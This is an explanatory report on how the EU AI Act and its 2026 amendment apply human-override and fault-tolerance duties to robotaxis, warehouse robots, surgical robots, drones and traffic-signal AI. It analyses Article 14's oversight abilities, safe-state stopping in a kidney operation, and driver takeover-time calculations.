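# Human override and fault tolerance for autonomous vehicles, robots and aircraft under the EU AI Act

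## High-risk autonomous systems and the laws that bind them

Autonomous vehicles, robots and aircraft sense their surroundings and steer their own movements, with a person in control only part of the time or not at all. Two kinds of protection can limit the harm when such a machine goes wrong. A person can override it by replacing, cancelling or reversing what it has decided or is doing, or its designers can make it tolerate faults, so that a broken sensor or a wrong calculation does not cause an injury. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires both for the AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 covers human oversight, including the power to override and stop a system, and Article 15 covers robustness against errors and faults.

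The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It covers software for hiring and policing as well as machines that move, most of which already had their own safety laws. The legislators did not add the new duties to all of those laws in the same way. Articles 14 and 15 apply directly to surgical robots but not to self-driving cars or drones. Instead, the European Commission, the EU's executive, must consider the duties when it writes the detailed rules for cars and aviation. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved machinery, and with it most robots, into the group covered indirectly.

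### Faults, safe states and the human role

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A *fault* is a defect or abnormal condition that could cause trouble, such as a scratch on the lens of a robot's distance sensor. An *error* is the wrong value or state that the fault produces inside the system, such as a distance reading of five metres for a worker who is two metres away. A *failure* occurs when the system no longer does what it should, as when the robot reaches the worker without slowing down. Fault tolerance means preventing faults from causing failures. For example, a second sensor that disagrees with the scratched one can expose the error in time for the robot to brake.

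The chain is harder to trace in a system that has learned from data. A neural network can mistake a pedestrian for a signpost even when every part works as built, and the fault, if it is one, lies somewhere in the training data or the design. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interprets the legal notion of failure broadly enough to cover such cases. On that reading, failure or malfunctioning can mean a wrong output, a loss of function, performance that drifts over time, or a response that comes too late. The cause may be inside the product, like a programming error, or outside it, like input in an unforeseen format.

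A *safe state* is a condition in which a machine poses no unreasonable risk. For a robot arm behind a fence, that usually means standing still with the power off. Standing still is a poor safe state for a car in the fast lane of a motorway, and switching off the motors is a worse one for a drone above a street. The kind of fault tolerance a machine needs therefore depends on its safe state. A *fail-safe* system goes to a safe state after a fault, as a lift brake does when it closes during a power failure. A *fail-operational* system keeps performing its function after a fault, as an airliner's flight controls do when one computer fails and another takes over. Fail-operational designs cost more because they need spare capacity that can perform that function.

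With a *human in the loop*, a machine cannot act until a person approves, as when a surgical robot plans a cut and waits for the surgeon's consent. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as when a remote supervisor follows several delivery drones and can order any of them to land. An inattentive person therefore holds the machine back in the first arrangement but lets it carry on in the second. The AI Act defines neither phrase, and its own term, human oversight, allows both arrangements.

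### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 of the Act classifies an AI system as high-risk based on either the product it belongs to or the use its maker intends.

Under the product route in Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I of the Act, or be such a product itself. Second, that law must require a third party to assess the product before it goes on the market. For many products the third party is a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a national authority has designated; for cars it is a public approval authority. The same rule applies whether the AI is supplied inside the machine or separately. According to the European Commission, a software update, an add-on or a remote service can be high-risk in its own right, which matters for vehicles that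 receive new driving software over the air.

Some product laws let a manufacturer check its own product if it follows harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that give a presumption of conformity with the law. The Commission's draft still treats the AI in such a product as high-risk, because otherwise manufacturers could choose their own risk class by choosing a procedure. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, a manufacturer that could check its own product does not lose that option, or have to hire a notified body, merely because the product contains high-risk AI.

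The listed-use route in Article 6(2) depends on what the provider intends the system for. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including biometrics, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure includes the management and operation of road traffic, which brings traffic signals under the Act. The list is exhaustive, but the Commission can add to it. When adding uses, the Commission must consider how autonomously a system acts and whether a human can override a harmful decision, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

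Article 6(3) exempts systems on the list from the high-risk classification if they pose no significant risk. The provider has to show that the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or only prepares an assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. The European Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement has no effect on whether an intended use is on the list, and that a provider cannot make a system low-risk by requiring such involvement. This seems right, because the law requires human oversight *because* a system is high-risk, and a company that could escape the classification by promising oversight would also escape the rules on whether that oversight works. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a provider also cannot escape it by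 forbidding high-risk uses in the terms and conditions while its marketing encourages them.

The draft guidelines are the best available evidence of how authorities will read Article 6, but the European Commission describes them as non-binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They date from May 2026, two months before the amendment. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

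The Act divides responsibility for a high-risk system mainly between its *provider* and its *deployer*. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it under its own authority. For a surgical robot, these are typically the manufacturer and the hospital. A company that builds a driving system and uses it to run its own robotaxis would be both. A private owner who uses a self-driving car for shopping trips is neither, because the definition of deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The Act applies to any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

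### What counts as a safety component

Most of these machines enter the product route because their AI is a safety component. Under Article 3(14), a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". Machinery law defines the term differently, but the European Commission regards that definition as irrelevant to the AI Act.

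Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 left both ways in place and explained what a safety function is. A component has one if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce a risk of harm to people or property. The wording is almost the same as in the draft guidelines from two months earlier, so the draft's examples remain useful. One is a vision system that detects a person in a robot cell and triggers a stop. Another is an AI system that supervises, in real time, a different component that performs a safety function. A company that adds an AI monitor to a risky system has therefore added a second safety component, which is classified separately.

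The provider largely controls how a system's purpose is judged, because it writes the instructions and sales material. It has much less control over what happens when the system fails. On that question, the draft treats system architecture and "failure modes and effects" as the key evidence. The quoted term comes from a standard exercise in which engineers go through a system's parts, ask how each could fail, and trace the consequences. Their analysis can therefore determine the system's legal status. A provider may offer lane assistance to make driving more pleasant, but it is a safety component because unexpected steering can cause a collision. AI that selects which parts of a field to spray with chemicals is also a safety component, because it might overlook people nearby. A farm drone's harvest-forecasting AI normally is not, because a bad forecast hurts nobody.

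The amendment then added two paragraphs to Article 6. Under Article 6(1a), an AI system is not a safety component if it serves only aspects of convenience, automation, quality control, user assistance or better performance and service that have no bearing on safety. Under Article 6(1b), a system is still a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The legislators explained in a recital, one of the numbered reasons that precede a law's articles, that the old definition risked stretching the high-risk class further than the risks justified. The new text may help providers of smart thermostats, but it changes little for heavy machines that move among people. Even if a provider describes automated steering as automation or convenience, Article 6(1b) makes it a safety component because its failure would endanger people.

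Article 3(14) mentions danger to property, while Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. Suppose a warehouse robot works in an area closed to people and its AI serves only to optimise routes. If that AI fails, the robot can crush goods and nothing else. The general definition in Article 3(14) seems to cover the AI, Article 6(1a) seems to exempt it, and Article 6(1b) does not clearly bring it back in. It is hard to tell from the text whether property was left out of Article 6(1b) deliberately.

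Under a third addition, Article 6(1c), a third-party assessment no longer counts towards high-risk status if the product needs it only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as its use of the radio spectrum. Nearly every modern robot contains a radio, so without this addition the wireless module might have made it unclear whether the whole machine was high-risk.

### Section A, Section B and three legal verbs

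Annex I has two sections, and which one a product falls under matters more in practice than anything in the definition. Section A lists laws on toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment and medical devices, among others. Section B lists laws on road vehicles, agricultural vehicles, civil aviation, rail and marine equipment. Machinery was the first entry in Section A until Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 deleted it and added the machinery regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, to Section B as point 21. The change was contested, and the arguments are covered with the rules for robots. Medical devices remain in Section A. They are at point 11 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, which reproduces the list as it stood before the change, and the amendment did not alter that entry.

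Article 2(2) excludes high-risk AI in Section B products from nearly the whole Act. The provisions that still apply are Article 6(1), which classifies the system; the new Article 60a, which allows member states to permit tests in real-world conditions; and Articles 102 to 112, which amend the sector laws and contain transitional and review provisions. The articles on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments for trying out new systems, apply only once the sector law has incorporated the high-risk requirements. Articles 14 and 15 do not apply, so a robotaxi manufacturer cannot infringe Article 14. Its oversight obligations come only from vehicle law, and those who write that law decide what to require.

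Three verbs describe how strongly the Act's requirements bind in each case.

The requirements apply to Section A products. The provider of a surgical robot, for example, must meet them, and the assessment under medical device law must cover them. However, under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit individual requirements where a Section A law already protects people at least as well, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. It must specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

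Under vehicle and aviation law, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account, but only when it adopts detailed rules on AI systems that are safety components. Articles 107 and 109 add this duty to the two main regulations on motor vehicles, and Article 108 adds it to the civil aviation regulation. The duty has no deadline and prescribes no result. The Commission could consider the oversight requirement, conclude that a driverless car needs something else, and still comply with the law. According to a recital of the 2026 regulation, the sector rules will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course", but recitals do not themselves create legal duties.

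Machinery law must *reflect* the AI Act's requirements, which is a stronger obligation than the one in vehicle and aviation law to take account of them. The Commission has to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation, ensure protection consistent with the AI Act, and have the new rules apply by 2 August 2028. Vehicle and aviation rules need only take account of the requirements for the system itself, which are Articles 8 to 15. Machinery rules must also reflect the articles on quality management, automatic logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Neither list includes Article 26, on the duties of deployers, so machinery law will probably not give a warehouse operator the same oversight duties that a hospital will have under the Act.

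The commentary *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection for machinery as relocated, not dropped. That is a fair account of the plan, but it will not be a fair account of the law until the new machinery rules exist. The instruction refers to the "relevant requirements", which leaves the Commission to judge which ones suit a machine. The European Parliament and the Council, the two EU legislators, then have two months to object and can extend that period by two more. Ordinarily, the Commission has to finish by the beginning of June 2028.

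Point 20 of Annex I includes the civil aviation regulation only as far as it concerns the design, production and marketing of unmanned aircraft and their engines, parts and remote controls. AI in an airliner's cockpit is therefore not high-risk under that entry. However, the instruction in Article 108 applies to AI systems that are *safety components*, a wider class than high-risk systems, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 extended the instruction from six articles of the aviation regulation to thirteen. On that wording, the Commission must also consider the high-risk requirements whenever it writes detailed rules on AI that affects the safety of crewed aircraft.

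### The 2026 amendment and the new dates

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, dates from 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. The important parts for vehicles, robots and aircraft are the revised definition of "safety component", the transfer of machinery, the provision for real-world tests, and a postponement. Much of the regulation covers other subjects. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, softens the duty to train staff in AI, reduces paperwork for smaller companies and gives the Commission's AI Office more power over systems built on general-purpose models.

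The legislators postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were not ready and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies. The general application date was originally 2 August 2026. High-risk systems on the listed-use route, such as traffic-signal control, now have to comply from 2 December 2027, and those on the product route from 2 August 2028. The delay does not affect the instructions to the Commission about vehicle and aviation rules, which have applied since 27 July 2026.

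Article 111(2) also exempts systems from the Act if they were on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption applies to a type and model rather than to individual units, so a manufacturer that sells the first unit of a surgical robot in July 2028 can go on selling identical robots for years without meeting the new requirements. Significant design changes may come sooner in software than in hardware. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

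### Five systems classified

The table applies these rules to five systems. "Requirements" means those in Articles 8 to 15, including human oversight and robustness.

| System | Route and governing law | High-risk? | How the requirements reach it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi's driving system | Article 6(1); vehicle law, Section B | Yes | The Commission must take them into account in vehicle rules | No deadline; instruction in force since 27 July 2026 |
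| A warehouse mobile robot | Article 6(1); machinery law, Section B since July 2026 | If the AI is a safety component and the third-party condition is met | Machinery law must reflect them | 2 August 2028 |
| A surgical robot | Article 6(1); medical device law, Section A | If its AI affects safety and a notified body must assess the device | They apply directly | 2 August 2028 |
| A delivery drone | Article 6(1); aviation law, Section B | If its AI affects safety and aviation law requires third-party assessment | The Commission must take them into account in aviation rules | No deadline; instruction in force since 27 July 2026 |
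| AI that controls traffic signals | Article 6(2); Annex III, critical infrastructure | Yes | They apply directly | 2 December 2027; older systems for public authorities by 2 August 2030 |

A robotaxi's driving system is clearly high-risk. It steers and brakes a vehicle among other people, so a failure endangers them whatever purpose the provider states, and the vehicle needs official approval. A surgical robot's AI is almost as clearly high-risk if it guides or limits the instruments, but the same reasoning would not apply to an AI feature that only sorts recordings after an operation. Drones may not all meet the assessment condition. A large aircraft that needs certification meets it, while for a small one it depends on the procedure that aviation law sets for its class.

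The warehouse robot is the hardest to classify because its status depends on which tasks its engineers give to AI. In one design, a neural network detects people and decides when to stop. That network has a safety function, and it is high-risk if the robot or the component is on the machinery regulation's list of products that need closer assessment. In another design, AI only plans routes and assigns jobs, while an independent, conventional laser scanner cuts the power when anyone comes near. The scanner still stops the robot if the route planner fails, so there is a good argument that the planner's failure endangers nobody. The European Commission reasons similarly about AI that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines, noting that the AI controls no safety function and that the existing safety systems still work independently. That example comes from the listed-use route, so it supports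 the argument only by analogy. If the analogy holds, an independent protective system can take an AI system out of the high-risk class, which a promise of human supervision cannot do on the listed-use route.

In the Commission's view, AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights has a direct impact on road safety, but AI that analyses the same traffic and suggests a better flow, without triggering any change itself, does not. The Commission's examples also include robots that patrol heating plants on fixed routes and can only detect problems. They lack a safety function for the purposes of the critical infrastructure list because they cannot intervene in the plant. Whether such a robot could hurt somebody by driving into them is a separate question for machinery law and the product route.

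Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act where, and in so far as, anyone, whether an army or a private contractor, markets or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore imposes no requirements on an armed drone built only for the armed forces, however autonomous it is. Because the purpose must be exclusively military, defence or national security, the exclusion is narrow for products that also have a civilian market. If a manufacturer sells the same drone to an army and a parcel company, the exclusion covers only the army's use.

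## What the AI Act requires a human overseer to be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The 2026 amendment did not change the article's wording. Article 14 will apply directly to makers of surgical robots, but it will apply to cars, drones and most other robots only through the laws specific to those products. Any gap in Article 14 could therefore reappear in those laws.

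### Oversight and the other safeguards

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the current text, has five paragraphs. The first requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively throughout its use, with the help of suitable interface tools. In a machine, these would be displays, alarms and controls.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This covers risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, especially those that persist after the provider has met the other requirements. Article 9, on risk management, sets out measures in a similar order, as the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke shows. A provider must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control those it cannot eliminate, and also give deployers information and, where appropriate,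 training. The remaining risk must be acceptable. A provider that knows of a correctable defect should therefore correct it before relying on a person to watch for it.

Melanie Fink, a professor of European law who wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a 2026 commentary on the Act, argues that having a human overseer does not justify weakening other safeguards and that the overseer should never be the only protection against disaster (Leiden University, *Human in the loop*, 2026). The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, similarly warns that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

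Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build measures into the system, where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The Act allows "either one or both", so on a literal reading a provider could leave all the measures to the deployer, but Article 9 makes that hard to defend whenever a built-in measure would work.

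Recital 73, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes what built-in measures might look like. Where appropriate, the system should respond to its operator and have operational constraints that it cannot override itself. It should also help the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene. A recital creates no duty of its own, but this one addresses a weakness in some designs. If a robot's planning software can cancel a stop command, the overseer cannot be sure of stopping the robot.

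### Five abilities in an operating theatre

Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable its overseers to do. Suppose a surgical robot removes a tumour from a kidney. Its AI reads the camera images, marks the edge of the tumour on the surgeon's screen and proposes a cutting path. Once the surgeon approves the path, the robot moves the instruments along it while the surgeon watches.

The law for this example could still change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B, which would exempt them from the Act's high-risk requirements but let the Commission adopt specific rules later (Petrie-Flom Center, *AI in Medicine*). Parliament and the Council decided against the move in their May 2026 deal on the Digital Omnibus (Gleiss Lutz, *Healthcare and Life Sciences*). But the proposal is part of a separate reform of medical device law, which the law firm Taylor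 Wessing (2026) expects to become the main forum for the question. Parliament planned to vote on that reform in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026).

Point (a) of the list covers understanding the system's capacities and limits, and monitoring it for anomalies. The surgeon might need to know that the AI performs worse when smoke or blood obscures the camera. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the accuracy and robustness that the provider has tested, and any known circumstances that could reduce them. The surgeon cannot learn from the instructions that the lens has become dirty during an operation, so monitoring also needs a live signal, such as a warning that the AI's estimate of the tumour's edge has become uncertain.

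Point (b) concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. The provider has to enable the surgeon to "remain aware" of this tendency. This is a modest demand, since people can know about a bias and still have it. A stronger measure would be to ask the surgeon to mark the tumour's edge before the AI shows its own line.

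The surgeon must also be able to interpret the output correctly, under point (c). A line on the screen might mark the tumour itself or the tumour plus a safety margin, and a surgeon who confuses the two will misjudge the cut. Clear labelling solves that problem, but a harder one arises when the surgeon sees the tissue mainly through the system. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) discuss robotic surgery in which an overlay shows boundaries and risk zones that would otherwise be invisible, so the surgeon could not form the same judgement without it. They argue that effective oversight still requires an assessment that is at least partly independent of the system. A provider could preserve some independence by letting the surgeon hide the overlay and check the boundary with ultrasound.

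Under point (d), the overseer must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The surgeon can choose a conventional operation, reject the proposed path or take over the instruments, but cannot reverse a cut. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) criticises Article 14(4) for assuming that overseers can follow a system's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is feasible. The paper is about software agents, which pursue goals over many steps with little supervision, but the criticism also applies to surgery. It is only partly fair to the text, because "disregard, override or reverse" are alternatives, so the Act does not require every output to be reversible. But the surgeon has to override an irreversible action, such as a cut, before the robot carries it out.

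### When stopping is not safe

The last ability the Act requires, in point (e), is to intervene in the system's operation or to interrupt it through a stop button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". A robot arm behind a fence is usually in a safe state as soon as it halts, but in an operating theatre, halting and reaching a safe state can be many minutes apart.

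To limit bleeding, the robot first clamps the artery that supplies the kidney. It then cuts out the tumour, sews up the wound and releases the clamp. Suppose the surgeon presses stop halfway through the cut because the blade is drifting into healthy tissue. Freezing every arm would have been safe before the clamp went on, but now it would leave the kidney without blood, which it can survive only for a limited time. If the arms lose power and the clamp opens, the patient bleeds from an open wound. If the robot pulls out its instruments by itself, it may tear whatever they are holding.

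The provider should define the safe state in Article 14(4)(e) by what happens to the patient, separately for each phase of the operation. Because the provision refers to the *system* reaching a safe state, a provider might argue that a motionless robot is in one. That reading fits badly with paragraph 2, which directs oversight at risks to health, most obviously the patient's in this case.

A good stop function used in the middle of the cut would halt the blade at once, keep the clamp closed, hold the other arms steady and give the surgeon manual control. It would also show how long the kidney has been without blood. The Act's wording allows this, because a "similar procedure" can have several steps and because the overseer may intervene *or* interrupt. The hospital would still need a team that can finish the operation by hand if the robot's controls have failed.

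Gardhouse and colleagues point out that engineers can return a system to a safe state only if one exists, and that an agent's irreversible actions may leave none. In the kidney operation, the team cannot go back to the state before the cut, but it can still reach a safe state by closing the wound and restoring the blood supply. This counts as compliance only if "halt" covers the end of a controlled sequence as well as the moment when the motors stop. That is probably the best reading, but no court has had to rule on it, because Article 14 will not apply to any system before December 2027.

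### What "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves open

The provider must enable overseers to do these five things "as appropriate and proportionate", and the Act defines neither word. On a narrow reading, the phrase changes only how much of each ability an overseer needs. A surgeon, for example, would need a deeper understanding of an AI that identifies tissue than a warehouse supervisor would need of one that assigns jobs to robots. On a broad reading, a provider could leave out an ability altogether, such as the ability to stop the system, on the ground that stopping in mid-operation is dangerous.

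The wording gives the broad reading some support, since the qualifier comes before the whole list. But paragraph 1, which has no qualifier, requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, whatever a provider omits from the list. A robot without a stop function would therefore need an equivalent, such as immediate manual takeover.

Paragraph 3 ties oversight to the level of autonomy, which suggests that a more autonomous robot needs stronger oversight. But automation also makes oversight harder. Baum and Laux draw on Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which argued that automation often leaves people with a more demanding task and less practice at it. If this difficulty were a good reason to reduce the measures, the most autonomous machines would have the weakest oversight, contrary to what paragraph 3 suggests.

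The provider first decides what is proportionate, and for a surgical robot a notified body reviews that decision. Neither has much detailed guidance. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft European standard on oversight was still a working document in early 2026. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written a guideline on Article 14, though.

### Whether every action needs an override in real time

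Some of the Act's wording suggests that a person must be able to override every action. Oversight has to work while the system is in use, and the power to override applies "in any particular situation". Someone who only reads a surgical robot's logs the next morning cannot override what it does during the operation.

Paragraph 5 is good evidence against the strict view. It concerns remote biometric identification, such as finding a suspect's face in camera footage. Deployers may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. The legislators therefore knew how to require human approval before an action, but they did so for only one kind of system and wrote no such rule for surgical robots.

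A human in the loop has to approve an action before the system takes it, a role Baum and Laux call *constitutive*. They call the role of a human on the loop *corrective*, because the system acts unless the human intervenes. A surgeon's role is constitutive if a robot waits for consent to its cutting path, and corrective if the robot displays the path for five seconds and then cuts unless the surgeon objects.

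In their view, human oversight in the legal sense is a corrective role with extra conditions. The overseer must be systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the system consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. A surgeon who approves every path without looking at it takes part in the decision but does not oversee the system.

Most of Article 14(4) fits this account, because monitoring, overriding and interrupting are all ways of correcting a system. Paragraph 5 does not fit, because its double confirmation is an approval required before action, yet recital 73 describes it as an "enhanced human oversight requirement". Paragraph 4(b) also mentions systems that advise a person who then decides. The Act thus seems to accept approval as one form of oversight. Baum and Laux do not present their categories as an interpretation of the Act's terms, and their more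 important point still holds, that a person's consent protects nobody unless that person can judge what they are consenting to.

The surgeon in the kidney operation both approves the path and then watches for mistakes. Baum and Laux accept that one person may have to do both, but they warn that someone who helps to run a process becomes less able to view it critically. They suggest adding an independent reviewer at another level of the organisation and designing the system to show when the person's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. In a hospital, the reviewer could be a clinician who studies the robot's logs across many operations. Article 26 requires the hospital to keep the logs that it controls for at least six months.

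A review of that kind is *asynchronous* oversight, because it corrects only future behaviour. *Synchronous* oversight can change a decision before it takes effect, however long the person takes. In *anticipatory* oversight, people set limits in advance and revise them with experience. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The car acts too quickly for anyone to correct it in time, but a person might be able to adjust the braking's sensitivity. Whether limits set in advance can satisfy Article 14 is a separate question.

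The acceptable delay depends on the harm. *Human oversight of AI systems*, on the law-firm blog In Principle, describes an AI system that decides on pay rises, where the overseer checks only that the overall results stay within a defined level of parity. That may be enough for salaries, because an employer can correct an unfair one later, but it would not be enough for surgery.

On the most convincing reading, a person must be able to intervene throughout the system's use and, where feasible, before it causes irreversible harm, but does not need a veto over every movement. A surgical robot that adjusts its grip hundreds of times a second does not break the rule merely because no surgeon could veto each adjustment, but it probably would if the surgeon could not stop the cut. How quickly people can notice and stop such a cut is an empirical question, and Article 14 gives no figure.

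### Capability or result

If the robot injures a patient even though the surgeon had good training, a clear display and a working stop function, the injury alone would not prove a breach of Article 14. The Act requires that people be *able* to oversee the system, that oversight *aim* to prevent or minimise risks, and that the provider *enable* the overseer, but it does not guarantee that oversight will prevent harm.

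Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, calls Article 14 a "capability standard" and argues that it requires a human who can override the system, not just one who is present. He cites the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, under which adding a person who cannot overturn a system's output does not take the system out of the high-risk class. The guidelines interpret Article 6, so they support his reading only by analogy, but the wording of Article 14 supports it directly.

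Leiden University's summary of Fink's chapter similarly lists the overseer's authority, their comprehension of the system, and their working environment as the three markers of effective oversight. All three are conditions for good oversight rather than outcomes, and they are demanding. For example, a junior surgeon who understands the display perfectly but needs a senior colleague's permission to press stop lacks authority.

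Fink also argues that oversight works best when its goals are clear in advance and suit what people do well, and that people are not good at double-checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output. Her research concerns public authorities, but the lesson seems to apply to surgery too. A surgeon may be poor at spotting that the AI has drawn a boundary two millimetres too far left, but much better at deciding whether the patient can tolerate a longer operation.

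Bauer points out a weakness of a capability standard: an authority can easily see that a hospital has appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether that person would catch a mistake. The overseer may also lose this ability when a system works well, because they rarely need it. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight is effective.

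One reason to go beyond checklists is that Article 9(6) requires testing to ensure that a system complies with all the requirements in its section of the Act, including Article 14. Under Article 9(8), the provider must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has set beforehand. The legal standard is still whether people are able to oversee the system, but test results are the best evidence of that. For the kidney robot, a provider could insert errors into simulated operations and measure how often trained surgeons stop the blade before it reaches healthy tissue. One missed error would prove little, but if most surgeons missed most errors, it would be hard to argue that people can oversee the robot effectively, even with a good manual.

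### The provider's design and the deployer's staff

Article 14 binds the provider, and Article 26 binds the deployer, in this case the hospital. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to give them the support they need, and to monitor the system according to its instructions for use. If deployers have reason to think following the instructions may create a risk, they must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

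Gardhouse and colleagues think there is a gap between the two articles, in that providers must specify oversight measures but deployers do not have to implement them. They accept that deployers must follow the instructions for use, but doubt that this general duty clearly covers setting up complex oversight arrangements.

Article 13(3)(d) requires the provider to include the oversight measures in the instructions, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to follow those instructions. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". A deployer such as a hospital can therefore choose how to implement the measures, but the provision would make little sense if the deployer could ignore them.

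Gardhouse and colleagues are right, however, that much depends on what the provider writes in the instructions. If the instructions require a second surgeon who can complete the operation by hand, a hospital that leaves the post empty is not following them. If they require only "adequate supervision", an authority will struggle to show that any particular roster is inadequate. Vague instructions may also put the provider in breach of Article 13, which requires instructions to be complete and clear.

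Neither the provider nor the deployer can make up for the other's failure. A surgeon cannot stop a robot whose software does not respond to the command, and a working stop function is little use if nobody in the room knows how to continue the operation. The provider still has the greater responsibility, because it designs the system, chooses the measures for both sides and must consider what knowledge and training it can expect of users.

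Outside medicine, sector rules need not reflect Article 26, so this division of labour could cause problems. The maker of a warehouse robot could satisfy the new machinery rules partly by naming measures that the warehouse operator has no duty to carry out, unless workplace safety law or another rule imposes that duty.

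## Whether a person can intervene in time

Article 14 sets no time limit for an override, but in practice there usually is one. A surgeon whose robot is about to cut an artery, or a driver whose car is heading for a stationary lorry, has to act before the harm occurs, and even a working stop button does not help if it takes effect too late.

### The time budget

To override a machine, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and act. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* divides a driver's response into the same four phases, under the names perception, cognition, decision-making and response. Together they make up the intervention time. The machine then needs time of its own to brake, halt a heavy arm or land. An override prevents the harm only if

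intervention time + the machine's stopping time < time until harm.

Suppose a car is driving itself at 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, when an obstacle appears 150 metres ahead and the software does not react. If the car brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, or about 93 metres. The driver therefore has the remaining 57 metres, or about 1.6 seconds, to notice, understand, decide and press the brake.

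A driver at 130 km/h who brakes one second too late still hits the obstacle at about 81 km/h, because the car has used up 36 metres of braking distance at full speed. At 100 km/h, the driver would have 3.4 seconds before having to brake. At 130 km/h on a wet road that allows only 5 m/s² of deceleration, the driver would have about half a second. Swerving may take less room than braking, but the driver has to know whether the next lane is free.

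The same calculation applies to other machines. Robot safety rules use it to set a minimum distance between the robot and a worker, and aircraft designers have to assume a reaction time for the pilot.

### Approval, interruption and reversal

How much the budget matters depends on when the person steps in.

A person who must approve an action before the machine takes it has as long to decide as the machine can safely wait. A surgical robot can hold still for a minute while the surgeon studies the proposed cut. A car can prompt its driver to approve a lane change if it can safely stay in its lane while it waits. It cannot wait for approval to brake for a pedestrian, because at 130 km/h it travels 36 metres every second.

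A person can interrupt an action only in the time available. If a surgical blade moves at 2 millimetres per second and the nearest artery is 10 millimetres away, the surgeon and the robot have a total of five seconds to stop it. A supervisor can redirect a delivery robot that is slowly drifting off its route, but a single correction by a drone's flight controller happens too quickly for anyone to interrupt.

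Whether a person can reverse a machine's action afterwards depends on what the action did and hardly at all on how fast the machine acted. A warehouse worker can retrieve a parcel from the wrong bin however quickly a robot put it there, but nobody can reverse a collision.

When a machine acts quickly, people can still approve its plans in advance and undo harmless mistakes, but they often cannot interrupt a fast physical movement. Most research on how quickly people interrupt a machine concerns drivers, probably because carmakers have been selling cars that depend on drivers to intervene quickly.

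### How quickly drivers respond

SAE International, an engineering organisation, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the driver must supervise the car constantly. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a message on the display. EU rules call the Level 3 driver the fallback user.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from a request to take over, or a critical event on the road, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The 520 mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds. A driver who took that long in the motorway example would hit the obstacle at about 87 km/h.

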